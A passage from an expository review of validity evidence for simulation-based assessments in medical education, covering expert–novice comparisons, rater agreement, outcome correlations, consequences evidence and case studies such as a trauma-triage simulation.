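An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Investigators film 20 residents and 10 consultants suturing a pad of artificial skin. Two surgeons are trained to use an existing checklist and then score the videos with it, without knowing who is operating. Their scores agree closely, and the consultants do better than the residents. The investigators don't test whether the training changed how the surgeons score, or look into the few videos on which the surgeons disagreed.

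Under either rule, this study has evidence of internal structure, because the raters agree, and of relations with other variables, because the consultants do better. Those are the only two sources under the strict rule. The lenient rule adds a third by counting the training and blinding as response-process evidence, which is probably strong enough for the higher rating in the cleft lip review.

Now imagine 100 such studies from 2010 and another 100 from 2025, with no change at all in how investigators work.

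| What the investigators did about response process | Studies in 2010 | Studies in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed raters' errors or thinking | 6 | 6 |
| Only trained, blinded or calibrated the raters | 70 | 70 |
| None of these | 24 | 24 |
| **Total with evidence, strict rule** | **6** | **6** |
| **Total with evidence, lenient rule** | **76** | **76** |

A reviewer who applied either rule to both years would find no change. But if one team counted the 2010 studies strictly and another counted the 2025 studies leniently, the rate would appear to rise from 6% to 76%.

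More detailed write-ups can produce a false trend even when the rule stays the same. Jaworski and colleagues based their ratings only on what each publication explicitly reported, as reviewers usually must. If journals start asking authors to state whether raters were blinded, more articles will mention it and the lenient count will rise, even if raters work as before.

The strict rule can instead understate improvement. Suppose that 30 of the 100 studies in 2010 used trained or blinded raters without analysing their errors, and that 70 did so in 2025. Scores would have become fairer, but the strict count would stay at 6.

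### What the later reviews show about the trend

The reviews also differ in which studies they included. Cook and colleagues included only studies that aimed to evaluate an assessment. Jaworski and colleagues included studies of simulators built for teaching and excluded those that used an existing simulator only to test a separate rating scale, where reliability coefficients would be expected. In 14 of their 24 publications, the best evidence of learning was trainees' opinions, such as how confident they felt or how realistic they found the model. Given this selection of studies, it is unsurprising that few of the 24 had evidence of internal structure.

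The table's samples are too mismatched to show a trend over time. Read as a time series, the table would show a sharp rise in response-process evidence and a fall from 94% to 21% in evidence of relations with other variables. The fall is not believable, because a surgical department can easily compare its residents with its consultants, and the rise rests on the same mismatched samples. *A Scoping Review of Assessments in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Song, Cleaves and colleagues, 2025) is also evidence against such a fall. It examined 218 studies of tests in medical schools from 2004 to 2021, most of them outside simulation. Relations with other variables were still the most common source of evidence (63%), followed by internal structure (47%). The evidence was often richer than an expert–novice comparison, since some studies followed students from entrance tests to their performance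 as residents.

The orthopaedic review allows one comparison that avoids these problems, because the same two reviewers scored every tool on the same scale and their results include publication years. Five of the 24 tools have a study from 2020 or later. Their totals are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 out of 15, whereas the other 19 tools average more than 6. These scores suggest a decline, if anything, but five tools is a very small sample. Some of the recent scores also come from studies with comparison groups, whose investigators may have been more interested in a teaching method than in the checklist.

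Reporting of consequences evidence has not risen steadily either. The figures range from 0% in the cleft lip review to 38% in the orthopaedic one, and the 38% depends on lenient coding. Of the nine orthopaedic tools with any points for consequences, only one had a pass mark that the data supported well. For six tools, Li and colleagues found surveys in which users said the tool was useful. No publication in the cleft lip review reported a formally derived pass mark.

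The later reviews agree most closely on how little research measures patient outcomes. Li and colleagues list the variables that investigators compared with scores on the 24 orthopaedic tools. The most common was training level (18 tools), followed by a global rating of the trainee's performance (12 tools). None of the variables is a patient outcome, yet five tools earned the full 3 points for relations with other variables.

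Three of the reviews also graded how well the simulators teach, using versions of a scale that rises from learners' opinions to performance on the simulator, then performance with patients, and finally patients' health. In general surgery, only two simulators got beyond level 2, the point at which skills start to carry over into practice. None of the cleft lip simulators did. In *A systematic review of simulation-based training tools in plastic surgery* (2024), by Abelleyra Lastoria, Rehman and colleagues, only one model rose above level 3, and none reduced surgical complications or costs. These grades concern whether training carries over to patients, not whether a trainee's score predicts how she will operate. A simulator could teach well and still rank trainees badly. Answering either question requires observing trainees with real patients, which few investigators have done.

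Some studies go further. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, a study of how doctors triage injured patients, analysed users' actions during the simulation and compared their scores with their decisions in practice. Collecting such evidence is therefore feasible, but we can't tell from individual studies how common it has become.

To measure the trend properly, one team would have to draw random samples of early and late studies from the same specialties, hide the dates from the coders and apply a single written rule to every study. The later reviews were not designed for this. The coders would also have to apply the rule consistently. Jaworski and colleagues defined their criteria in detail and refined them during revision, but their two reviewers still disagreed about response process in six of the 24 publications and about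 content in nine. With that much disagreement, a change of a few percentage points over a decade would be very hard to detect.

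## Why is it weak evidence that experts outscore novices and that raters agree?

Most validation studies in simulation compare people at different levels of training, and many also report a coefficient of agreement between raters. Both results are easy to obtain and usually favour the test. Cook (2015), in *Much ado about differences*, argues that the expert–novice comparison adds little to a validity argument. His main objection is confounding, meaning that several explanations fit the same difference in scores.

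Cook imagines a test on which staff physicians outscore trainees. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the test measures proficiency in cardiology, proficiency in lung medicine, or grey hair. He credits this "grey hair index" to Geoff Norman, another researcher in medical education. A count of grey hairs would separate senior physicians from students quite well, but it would not be a sound basis for certifying a doctor.

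Finding no difference between experts and novices is more informative than finding one. Cook gives the example of checklists meant to measure clinical reasoning. More advanced doctors did not outscore less advanced ones on them, which was strong evidence against the checklists.

An invented example shows why the two results carry such different weight. Suppose the developers of a suturing test think there is a 50% chance that it measures suturing, a 40% chance that it measures something else that improves with surgical experience, such as sterile technique, and a 10% chance that it measures nothing related to experience. Surgeons will outscore students in 95% of studies if either of the first two is true, but in only 5% if the last is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, then gives these results.

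| What the test measures | Before the study | If surgeons score higher | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | 50% | 55% | 18% |
| Another skill that grows with experience | 40% | 44% | 14% |
| Nothing related to experience | 10% | 1% | 68% |

Finding that experts outscore novices raises the developers' confidence by only five points, to 55%, because experts would also be expected to score higher if the test measured sterile technique instead of suturing. A second comparison at another hospital would add less than half a point. The developers could instead check whether surgeons with higher scores have patients whose wounds hold better. If studies would find this correlation 80% of the time when the test measures suturing and 20% of the time when it doesn't, finding it would raise their confidence from 55% to 83%.

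Even so, finding no difference between experts and novices doesn't prove that a test is bad. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* notes that the supposed experts may not be experts. The test may also be so easy that everyone does well, or so hard that everyone does badly. A small study can miss a real difference by chance.

### Scores that separate groups but not people

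Educators ordinarily test people with similar training to find out which of them are good. They don't need a test to tell a consultant from a student. Cook points out that an expert–novice comparison instead starts with groups whose ability is presumably known and confirms that their average scores differ.

A simple calculation shows how impressive a result can look while being useless for the educator's purpose. Suppose equal numbers of novices and experts take a test. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, and the two group means are *d* apart. Each mean is then *d*/2 from the overall mean, so the gap between the groups adds *d*²/4 to the variance of 1 within them. The gap's share of the total variance is (*d*²/4)/(1 + *d*²/4), and the square root of that share is the correlation between group and score:

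r = d/√(d² + 4)

If the mean scores of experts and novices are two standard deviations apart, the correlation between group and score is r = 2/√8, or 0.71, which many readers would call strong. The calculation doesn't depend on why scores vary within each group, so r would be the same even if that variation were entirely random. In that case, a programme director who used the test to find the weakest of her second-year residents would do no better than chance.

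Mixing experts and novices can also create a correlation between two otherwise unrelated measures. Suppose experts are two standard deviations above novices on both a simulator and a supervisor's rating, but the two measures are unrelated within each group. They will still correlate at 0.5 across the whole sample, because the gap between the groups accounts for half the variance in each measure. Cook therefore recommends recruiting trainees like those who will eventually take the test, and comparing their scores with an independent measure of the same skill, taken at the same time or later.

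Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test looks more accurate when investigators try it on plainly ill and plainly healthy people than when doctors use it on uncertain cases. Cook cites research in which studies comparing known patients with a separate healthy group overestimated accuracy by a factor of three.

Cook doesn't want researchers to give up these comparisons, which are quick, cheap and statistically powerful. He thinks they are most interesting when groups that should differ don't, or when groups differ on something that shouldn't depend on training, such as professionalism.

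### What agreement between raters leaves open

Two raters can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose two surgeons mark residents on tissue handling, but both also give higher marks for speed. If tissue handling accounts for 40% of the variance in each surgeon's marks, speed for another 40%, and individual quirks for the remaining 20%, the surgeons' marks will correlate at 0.80. If speed and tissue handling are unrelated, each surgeon's marks will correlate at only 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) with tissue handling. Rater training could increase agreement while making the marks a worse measure of tissue handling, for example if an instructor taught both surgeons to reward speed.

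Mixing experts with novices also inflates reliability, the share of the variance in scores that is reproducible, because a gap between groups is highly reproducible. In the example with a gap of two standard deviations, reliability in the whole sample would be 0.5 even if the scores within each group were pure noise.

In *Ophthalmic simulated surgical competency assessment rubric (Sim-OSSCAR) for trabeculectomy*, four expert surgeons scored eight videos of a simulated glaucoma operation out of 40. Average scores ranged from 0.5 to 13.5 for the four novice videos and from 29.75 to 37.25 for the four videos of competent surgeons. The intraclass correlation for a single rater, calculated from the published scores, is 0.99 across all eight videos but 0.76 across the four competent surgeons. It is 0.97 across the four novices, but falls to about zero without the one who scored 13.5. Figures based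 on three or four videos are very imprecise, but the 0.99 mostly reflects the difference in scores between the two groups.

Even when raters agree on a person's score on one task, that score predicts little about how the person would do on another, which Cook and Hatala call a recurrent finding in the health professions. In one study, for example, 35 board-certified anaesthesiologists and 26 certified nurse anaesthetists each managed eight simulated emergencies during anaesthesia, drawn at random from a set of 12, with five minutes for each. Two raters scored all 488 performances and were consistent in identifying the key actions. The whole assessment, with eight scenarios and two raters, had a reliability of 0.80.

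The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliability changes with the length of a test. If one scenario has reliability *r*, then *k* scenarios have

R = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

With R = 0.80 and k = 8, r = 0.8/(8 − 7 × 0.8), or about 0.33. This calculation is simplified: it treats the scenarios as interchangeable and assumes that two raters score each one.

| Scenarios, each with two raters | Estimated reliability |
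|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.80 |
| 18 | 0.90 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.33 means that someone in the top half on one scenario has about a 61% chance of being in the top half on another, compared with 50% by chance alone. With two sets of eight scenarios, someone in the top half on one set has about an 80% chance of being in the top half on the other. Since the raters already agreed well, adding more of them would have helped much less than adding scenarios.

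Unlike the glaucoma figure, the reliability of 0.80 depends little on the difference between groups. The anaesthesiologists averaged 66.6% and the nurse anaesthetists 59.9%, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and removing it would lower the reliability only to about 0.78. The ranges overlapped almost completely, from 41.7% to 86.7% among the anaesthesiologists and from 38.3% to 80.4% among the nurse anaesthetists. Some practitioners in both groups failed to diagnose and treat the emergencies, which the investigators considered a possible danger to patients. A hospital would want to identify those practitioners, and comparing group averages doesn't do that.

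Choosing a test by how well its raters agree can lead to the wrong choice. Cook and Hatala report that, on average across studies, raters agree slightly more when they use checklists than when they give global ratings, but that global ratings are more consistent from one station to the next. They also warn that checklists are much less objective than they seem. Raters may need expertise to interpret what they see, and checklist items often reward thoroughness over the actions that best reflect competence.

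### Whether evidence builds up across papers

Investigators can reasonably reply that no single paper has to supply all the evidence for a decision. Cook and Hatala agree that one study is unlikely to do so, and advise educators to judge the whole body of work on a test. If one team examines reliability, another follows trainees into the operating room and a third studies the pass mark, many narrow studies could add up to a sound argument.

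The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery examination is a good case for checking this because many teams have studied it and the stakes are high. The American Board of Surgery made passing it a condition of eligibility for certification in general surgery. Candidates take a knowledge test and complete five keyhole-surgery tasks in a box trainer: moving pegs, cutting accurately, tying off tissue with a loop, and suturing with two kinds of knot. A systematic review found 23 studies of the examination and its predecessor, with 1,280 participants, published between 1998 and early 2013.

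In 15 years of research, 22 of the 23 studies reported evidence on relations with other variables, and 17 showed that total skills scores differed between levels of training. For the skills test, only three studies reported evidence on internal structure, three on consequences, two on content and two on response process. Fifteen of the 23 studies reported only one source of evidence, and for at least 14 of those it was relations with other variables.

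Some of the evidence was good. Skills scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.81 with ratings of surgeons removing gallbladders from real patients, which is outcome evidence. Nineteen of the 23 studies included people at more than one stage of training, so mixed groups may account for part of this correlation. But to produce a correlation of 0.8 by themselves, the groups would have to be four standard deviations apart on both measures. Gaps that large do occur between complete beginners and practising surgeons (the gap in the glaucoma study was nearly six), but it would be surprising if they explained the whole correlation. In the two studies with response-process evidence, investigators trained raters, checked their accuracy with blinded review of videos and retrained them where necessary.

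The gaps were in the evidence on content and consequences. The choice of tasks rested on a consensus of five expert surgeons, and the published account didn't explain how they reached it. All three studies of consequences concerned the pass mark, and none measured the examination's effects on trainees or patients. The reviewers concluded that such a high-stakes examination needed more evidence, especially of these two kinds. Evidence may also be harder to collect if researchers postpone it. The reviewers conceded that it was too late to justify the original choice of tasks, because surgeons who know the examination would find it hard to forget when asked what an ideal one would contain.

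The examination also didn't always change when the evidence was unfavourable. Several studies found that scores on the loop task didn't differ by level of experience. The organisers had left out two earlier tasks with similar weaknesses but kept this one, although it was the most expensive of the five. The reviewers suggested dropping it unless new evidence supported it.

Most simulation-based tests have been studied far less often. According to Cook and Hatala, the vast majority of validation studies in their field are about a newly created instrument. Evidence about a test can't build up across papers if each paper introduces its own.

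Combining evidence across studies has worked better where researchers followed people into practice. In *The negative consequences of consequential validity*, Norman (2015) considers the evidence good, and it comes from separate studies, that licensing and certification examinations predict later performance, as measured by peer review, malpractice and deaths among cardiac patients. He also defends carrying evidence from one setting to another, as a cardiologist does when she decides whether a drug trial applies to her own patients. If results applied only where investigators obtained them, he argues, few people would do such research and no editor would publish it. His defence is sound in principle, but it requires different studies to test different assumptions about the same scores.

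### Lower standards for low stakes

Another defence is that many simulation-based tests guide practice and feedback, so an inaccurate score does little harm. Cook and Hatala would even like more cheap, frequent, low-stakes assessments. Over time, a series of them could describe a trainee better than any single examination.

A low-stakes test needs less evidence, but the evidence still has to suit the test's purpose. If a suturing score is used to give a trainee feedback, it has to identify what she did badly, and an expert–novice comparison doesn't show that it can. Cook and Hatala also say that assessments used for research merit higher standards, so an investigator who uses a score to compare two teaching methods can't rely on less evidence just because no trainee will fail.

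The defence also depends on investigators stating what decision the scores are for, and Cook's detailed review found that they seldom do so in advance. Stakes can rise after the research is done. The laparoscopic surgery programme combined teaching with assessment, and its test became a requirement for certification while most of the published evidence still consisted of comparisons and correlations. Investigators who call a test low-stakes can't control who adopts it, but they can state which uses their evidence doesn't support.

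### The dispute over consequences

Some theorists deny that missing evidence of consequences is a gap in validity. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that the standard definition of validity combines two questions that need separate answers: what a score means, and whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. He gives the example of a biology test that pupils must pass to finish high school. Questions that match the curriculum support the claim that the test measures knowledge of biology, but they don't settle whether a school should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail. If the requirement led more pupils to stay in school, that would be a reason to keep it, but not evidence that the test measures knowledge of biology.

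Cizek argues that strong evidence on one question can't make up for weak evidence on the other, and that nobody has ever produced the single integrated judgement that Messick's definition calls for. He would keep the other four sources as validity evidence and assess consequences with the methods of programme evaluation, such as cost-benefit analysis and consultation with the people affected. He quotes another measurement specialist, William Mehrens, who argues that whether a high reading on the prostate-specific antigen test accurately indicates cancer is a separate issue from what happens after treatment. Cook and Hatala use the same blood test to argue the opposite, that a test's value depends on what follows from it.

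Norman's objection is more practical. He finds Messick's vocabulary obscure and complains that the headings don't suggest what studies to do. Someone who wanted to know about reliability under the old scheme did a reliability study, but a researcher who turns to consequences under the new one has to think about everything from pass-fail errors to unintended effects on learning. He quotes the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his co-authors, who complained in 2004 that a theory that treats every concern about testing as relevant gives working researchers no sense of direction.

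Messick's defenders can reply to Cizek with Messick's own view that bad consequences count against validity when they stem from a fault in the test. Cizek describes such a case, an experiment in which people packed golf balls from an assembly line placed very close to them. Men did worse than women because their longer arms were cramped. The men's failure rate showed that the test of packing speed was partly a test of arm length. Cizek accepts that consequences can expose a badly specified construct in this way, but considers it rare.

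Kane replies that consequences are what he calls the bottom line in evaluating a decision procedure, because an institution will probably abandon a procedure that fails to achieve its goals or costs too much, even if the information behind it is perfectly accurate. For example, a hospital that makes residents repeat a suturing course needs to know whether the course helps them. Evidence about what their scores mean cannot show this.

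The two sides disagree mostly about terms, and less about what educators should do. Cizek regards evidence about what scores mean as necessary but not sufficient to justify using a test, so under his position educators still need to study a test's effects before relying on it. He also can't easily treat all the evidence classified as consequences as a matter of policy. For example, a pass mark of 16 points implies that a trainee who scores 16 is ready and one who scores 15 is not, which is partly a claim about what the scores mean.

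His division does affect who is responsible for consequences. If they are a matter of policy, a test's developers can leave them to the hospitals and boards that adopt it, which may assume that the developers have already checked them. Health professions education is moving away from this division. *Validity in the Next Era of Assessment* (2024) predicts that the field's idea of validity will change as assessment gives priority to patient care and fairness to learners.

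### Testing the most doubtful assumption first

Norman's complaint that the five sources give researchers no direction is partly justified. Cronbach's distinction between weak and strong programmes of validation partly answers it. The unplanned validation that Norman criticized is the weak programme, in which researchers welcome any correlation between test scores and something else. In the strong programme, they state what they think the scores mean and look for the findings most likely to prove them wrong.

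A comparison of known groups can belong to either programme. A team that compares students with consultants because both are available is following the weak one. A team following the other chooses groups for which rival explanations predict different results. For example, if a critic suggests that a virtual-reality suturing score mainly reflects skill with game controllers, the team could compare surgeons who never play video games with expert gamers who have never operated. If the gamers scored higher, that would seriously undermine the intended interpretation. If the surgeons scored much higher, the critic's explanation would be much less plausible.

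The strong programme is hard to carry out in a field with little theory about what surgical skill consists of. Kane's chain of inferences is more manageable because researchers can look for weak points in a particular use of scores without first having a complete theory of the skill. Cook and Hatala turn this into a procedure in which researchers, before collecting data, write down as many assumptions as they can find, rank them by how doubtful they are, and plan a study that could confirm or refute each one. For a virtual-reality test, they list the assumptions that the task is relevant to clinical work, that the scoring algorithm captures its important elements, that there are enough varied tasks to judge a trainee reliably, and that making trainees practise until they reach a target score benefits them.

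An expert–novice comparison is convenient but barely tests any of these, and an investigator who has skipped the list may settle for it. In Cook and Hatala's lumbar puncture example, the weak point is that nobody has directly compared simulated with real performance, so they plan to correlate residents' simulator scores with assessments of their punctures on the wards.

Assumptions have to be ranked by the stakes and the cost of testing them as well as by doubt, because doubt alone can point to a study that nobody can afford, such as one that follows thousands of patients to detect a rare complication. But some doubtful assumptions are inexpensive to test. Investigators who suspect that raters are rewarding speed can check without recruiting another trainee, by showing the raters the same videos at a different playback speed or asking them to explain their marks.

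## What does the rarely reported evidence look like when someone collects it?

Few simulation researchers have collected evidence on response process, results in real practice or consequences, but there are examples of each. Collecting it might take an afternoon, if the question is why two raters disagreed about a video, or years, if simulator scores have to be linked to patients' records.

### Tracing disagreements between raters

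An investigator who wants response-process evidence about raters can start with existing ratings in which two or more raters scored the same videos. She calculates how well they agree on each checklist item, not just on the total. For the items with the lowest agreement, she watches the videos again and asks the raters how they understood each item. She can then rewrite the items, move the camera or retrain the raters, and repeat the scoring to see whether agreement improves.

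Van der Heide and colleagues (2006), whom Cook and colleagues quote, collected some of this evidence for a checklist used with videotaped resuscitation scenarios. They measured agreement between raters with kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Eleven items had a kappa below 0.50. One was whether the examinee had evaluated the patient's response to extra fluid. The evaluation came at the end of the scenario and was hard to see on the tape. Some raters left three items blank, probably because the tape didn't show the action properly. Agreement was also low on giving oxygen and on the decision to insert a breathing tube, apparently because some raters didn't know when to award the mark.

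These faults need different remedies, because a rater who can't see what the examinee is doing needs a better camera angle, while one who is unsure what counts as correct needs a clearer criterion. A single coefficient for the whole checklist would have revealed neither fault. But van der Heide and colleagues were partly guessing at what the raters had been thinking, as the words "probably" and "apparently" indicate.

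Investigators can also test whether a camera captures what an examiner needs. In *Exploring the Feasibility of an Examiner-Worn Neck-Mounted Camera*, evaluators scored a practical clinical examination live and later scored it again from video. Most of the 26 checklist items had 75% to 100% agreement between the two scorings. Agreement was 100% on the placement of one chest electrode, but only 50% on whether the examinee had told the patient to relax. Differences in strictness between evaluators can't explain the disagreement, because each evaluator's video scores were compared with their own live scores. The recording may have missed quiet speech, or the evaluators may have been unsure what counted as an instruction. Kappa for individual evaluators ranged from 0.26 to 0.91, so video was a good substitute for live scoring for some evaluators but a poor one for others.

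Only one of the 217 studies in Cook's detailed review reported the effect of rater training. In *Residents lack knowledge and practical skills in handling the difficult airway* (Rosenstock et al., 2004), observers rated crisis resource management, which covers skills such as teamwork and leadership in an emergency. Two trained observers' scores correlated at 0.43. A third observer without this training gave significantly lower scores, which correlated with theirs at only 0.09 and −0.01.

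That is a large gap, but the single untrained observer may have been an unusual rater. Investigators could separate the effect of training from differences between raters by randomly assigning raters to training or no training, or by having the same raters score videos before and after training. One programme that trained medical students to score simulated emergencies in children measured agreement at each stage. At the end, 10 of 15 pairs of raters had moderate to high agreement and five still had low agreement. Without that check, the organisers might have assumed that everyone who finished the course could rate.

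### Recording what examinees think and do

To learn what examinees are thinking, an investigator can ask a few of them to think aloud. She has them practise on an unrelated puzzle until they are used to talking continuously, then records them as they take the test. If talking would disrupt the task, as it might during a difficult suture, she can play the video back afterwards and ask what they were thinking at each point, though people may then give reasons they didn't have at the time. Two coders then sort the remarks by whether they concern the intended skill or something else, such as guessing what the examiner wants or working out how the machine counts errors. If trainees with high scores talk mostly about the machine, the scores probably don't measure what the developers intended.

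This evidence is easier to collect in computer-based tests, because the software can log every action. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* describes SONAR, an online simulation for emergency physicians at hospitals without a trauma centre. The physicians see a stream of patients and decide which injured ones to transfer to a better-equipped hospital. Vital signs update every 10 seconds, and severely injured patients who don't get appropriate treatment deteriorate and die. According to the server logs, physicians spent an average of 2.6 minutes on each case. They ordered tests in 82% of cases, treated the patient in 65% and consulted a specialist in 22%.

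The log makes it unlikely that many physicians clicked through without reading, but it doesn't show that they based their decisions on the injuries. The investigators could have tested that more directly by giving some physicians a case with normal blood pressure and others the same case with low blood pressure, and comparing how many in each group transferred the patient.

The investigators also surveyed the physicians and interviewed 12 of them. Of the 36 who answered the questionnaire, 20 said that SONAR was frustrating and 13 that it was confusing. The frustrated interviewees mostly described struggling with the interface, and one described learning to play the game while trying to make decisions. Physicians' scores may therefore partly reflect how quickly they learned the controls. The investigators used the interviews as evidence on acceptability and content, but this finding is equally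 evidence on response process.

Comparing a simulator with the real instrument can also produce this kind of evidence, as it did in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment tool in colonoscopy* (Jaensch, Jensen and colleagues, 2023). In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera through the large bowel and inflates the bowel with air by completely covering a button with a finger. The simulator has an optical sensor instead, which reacts as soon as the finger comes close, so it registers air that the doctor didn't mean to give and counts it towards the simulated patient's discomfort. Jaensch and colleagues therefore left discomfort out of their score. Under response process, they listed only that one person had instructed and supervised all the participants, although the sensor problem is much better evidence about what the scores mean.

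### Linking scores to work with patients

To collect outcome evidence, investigators first give trainees the simulation-based test. They then measure how well the trainees care for patients, either by having assessors who don't know the test results watch them or by extracting information from medical records. Finally, they check whether trainees who did better on the test also did better at work.

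A meta-analysis of the literature up to February 2013 found 33 such studies, with 1,203 participants, most of them doctors in postgraduate training. The table gives its pooled correlations. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that someone in the top half on the simulator is also in the top half at work, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. With no relationship, that chance would be 50%.

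| Measured at work | Studies | Pooled correlation (95% confidence interval) | Chance of being in the top half at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What clinicians did | 27 | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.62) | 67% |
| Time taken | 7 | 0.44 (0.15 to 0.66) | 65% |
| Patient outcomes | 5 | 0.24 (−0.02 to 0.47) | 58% |

The first correlation is strong enough that a programme director could use simulator scores to decide which residents to supervise most closely, though a third of the residents in the top half on the simulator would be in the bottom half at work. The evidence on patient outcomes is much weaker: it comes from five studies, and the interval ranges from no relationship to a moderately strong one.

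A patient's recovery also depends on how ill the patient was and who else was in the room, and this noise lowers the correlation. If *ρ* is the correlation between two perfectly measured variables, the expected correlation between the actual measurements is

r = ρ × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose, using invented figures for reliability, that the simulator score has a reliability of 0.8 and a trainee's complication rate, based on few patients, has one of 0.25. A correlation of 0.54 between skill on the simulator and the trainee's underlying complication rate would then be observed as 0.24. A weak observed correlation can therefore come from an unreliable measure of outcomes as well as from a poor simulator.

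Other influences push the pooled figures up. Some studies may have mixed beginners with experienced clinicians, which inflates correlations. Investigators may also be more likely to publish studies that find a correlation. And a pooled correlation is an average across many tests, so it can't show how well any particular test predicts patient care. The meta-analysis found large correlations for three tools and concluded that tools with established validity evidence might replace workplace-based assessment for selected procedural skills. This is a narrower claim than saying that simulator scores in general predict patient care.

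Only two of these 33 studies also reported evidence on response process, and only one reported evidence on consequences. A team that finds a weak correlation with patient care and has no response-process evidence can't easily tell whether the problem is with the raters, the simulator or the clinical measure.

### Triage decisions in a simulation and in practice

The SONAR investigators compared physicians' decisions in the simulation with their decisions about real patients. Each physician's simulation included 13 severely injured patients, 13 with minor injuries and 10 distracting cases without injuries. The investigators obtained records of injured patients whom 38 of the physicians had treated between January 2021 and October 2024. They calculated an injury severity score for each patient and checked whether the physician had transferred the severely injured ones, as guidelines recommend.

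They separated the ability to tell severe injuries from minor ones, which they call perceptual sensitivity, from a general willingness to transfer patients. A physician who transfers everybody never misses a severe injury, but shows no skill in recognising one. Their formula for sensitivity is

d′ = ln(severe cases transferred / severe cases kept) − ln(minor cases transferred / minor cases kept)

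A physician who transfers severe and minor cases at the same rate scores 0.

Sensitivity in the simulation didn't correlate with sensitivity in practice across the whole group. The investigators had planned to analyze separately the physicians who saw at least 10 severely injured patients a year. Among them, the correlation was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.76). Among the others, it was −0.26 (−0.87 to 0.50). The investigators had wanted 64 participants. They invited 180 physicians and raised the payment from $100 to $150 when few came forward, but only 45 used the simulation.

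The small number of cases per physician probably matters as much as the small number of physicians. Physicians finished about 20 of the 26 injury cases on average. A physician who transfers 8 of 10 severe cases and 4 of 10 minor ones has a sensitivity of 1.79, just below the group's median of 1.9. Transferring one more severe case raises it to 2.60, above the upper quartile of 2.51. One case can also shift a physician's sensitivity in the records. For a physician who saw only 12 severely injured patients over the whole period, transferring four of them instead of three would change it by 0.41, about half the group's interquartile range. The lack of correlation among physicians with few severe cases could therefore be a failure of the simulation or noise.

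The results on willingness to transfer are more troubling. In the simulation, physicians transferred 84% of severely injured patients and 37% of those with minor injuries. In practice, the median physician transferred 2 of the 9 severely injured patients they saw in a year, and 15 of the 579 with minor injuries. A hospital that relied on the simulation would conclude that its physicians transfer too many patients, when they actually keep most of the severely injured ones.

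One reason may be that half of the simulated injuries were severe, compared with fewer than 2% of the real ones. At the simulation's rate, the median physician would transfer more than 200 patients with minor injuries a year, which no hospital system would tolerate. The correlation between physicians' willingness to transfer patients in the simulation and in practice was only 0.22 and could easily be zero. If it had been strong, the simulation could still have been used to rank physicians, despite the difference in averages. The investigators suggest that they had made transfers too easy. To speed up decisions, they offered 25 options for managing each patient, down from 250 in an earlier version, and removed much of the effort that a real transfer involves.

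They concluded that SONAR is good enough for developing and testing ways to improve diagnosis, but not for replacing assessment at work. They deliberately put off studying consequences, to understand the scores before anyone used them. That order makes sense for a new test. If a hospital had retrained physicians based on their willingness to transfer patients in the simulation, it would have been acting on a score with no demonstrated relation to their practice.

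### Effects of tests and of the decisions based on them

Consequences evidence is easily confused with outcome evidence because both can involve patients. Outcome evidence might show that surgeons with higher suturing scores have fewer wound infections, while consequences evidence might show that a hospital has fewer wound infections because it introduced the suturing test. A test could have either without the other. An accurate test does nothing for patients if nobody acts on the scores, and an inaccurate one might help them if trainees practise more because they are afraid of failing it.

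Investigators can search for an assessment's consequences systematically with a classification published in 2016. They consider whether the assessment affects examinees, teachers or other people, such as patients. For each group, they separate the effects of taking the test from the effects of using the scores, and ask whether each effect was intended and whether it was beneficial. The classification also covers factors that shape these effects, such as the choice of pass mark, the labels attached to scores and any unfair differences between groups of examinees. Its term for these factors is "preconsequences", because they come before any actual effect.

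| Part of the classification | Example for a suturing test | How an investigator could study it |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of taking the test | Trainees practise more beforehand, or neglect skills that aren't on the checklist | Assign trainees at random to a test or no test, and later assess both groups in another way |
| Effects of using the scores | Trainees who fail take an extra course and suture better, or lose confidence | Follow trainees after the decision, with a comparison group |
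| Pass mark, labels and fairness | Competent left-handed trainees fail because of how the pad is mounted | Compare pass rates between groups that should do equally well, and try different pass marks |

The 2016 classification also ranks the evidence. Satisfaction surveys are weak evidence. Improvement when trainees retake the same test is also weak evidence, because they may have learned elsewhere. Even a carefully derived pass mark is fairly weak evidence until someone checks what happens when a programme uses it. For a lumbar puncture test, the two researchers imagine randomly assigning residents at 10 institutions to the current pass mark or a stricter one, then comparing how many punctures the residents perform and how often complications occur.

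Studies of real effects can be quite simple. Stefanidis and colleagues (2009) had trainees practise a keyhole-surgery task on a simulator until they reached targets based on experts' performance. The study tested whether measuring the smoothness and length of hand movements, in addition to time, changed how long people trained. Four participants practised more as a result, by an average of 25 repetitions. The extra measures therefore affected training, but the study does not show that the additional practice helped patients.

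Unfavourable findings are just as useful. Outside simulation, Kroboth and colleagues (1996) studied an exercise in which a faculty member watches an intern examine a patient and then gives feedback. Interns recalled only 46% of the points that the faculty evaluators said they had made. The exercise was partly meant to teach, so it failed to achieve an intended effect. Measuring agreement between evaluators would not have revealed this failure.

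Investigators still have to find the cause of a disappointing result. If trainees who fail a suturing test don't improve after a remedial course, the checklist may contain bad items, the pass mark may be so high that competent trainees fail, the test may measure the wrong skill, or the course may not work. The first three are problems with the test, and investigators need the other kinds of validity evidence to tell the four apart.

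### Feedback from an echocardiography test

*Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* (Hodwitz, Rambihar and colleagues, 2025) studied the consequences of a low-stakes test meant to show cardiology trainees what to practise in echocardiography (heart ultrasound). Because nobody would pass or fail, the investigators prioritised two of Kane's inferences: whether the scores and comments described the performance well, and whether they led trainees to learn.

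In 2017, 14 trainees produced 11 standard views of the heart on a simulator and named the structures they saw. One rater scored each trainee in person, three others scored the videos, and all four wrote comments. Trainees could read the comments and watch their own recordings online. Two weeks later, the investigators interviewed the trainees by phone about the feedback and whether they had acted on it.

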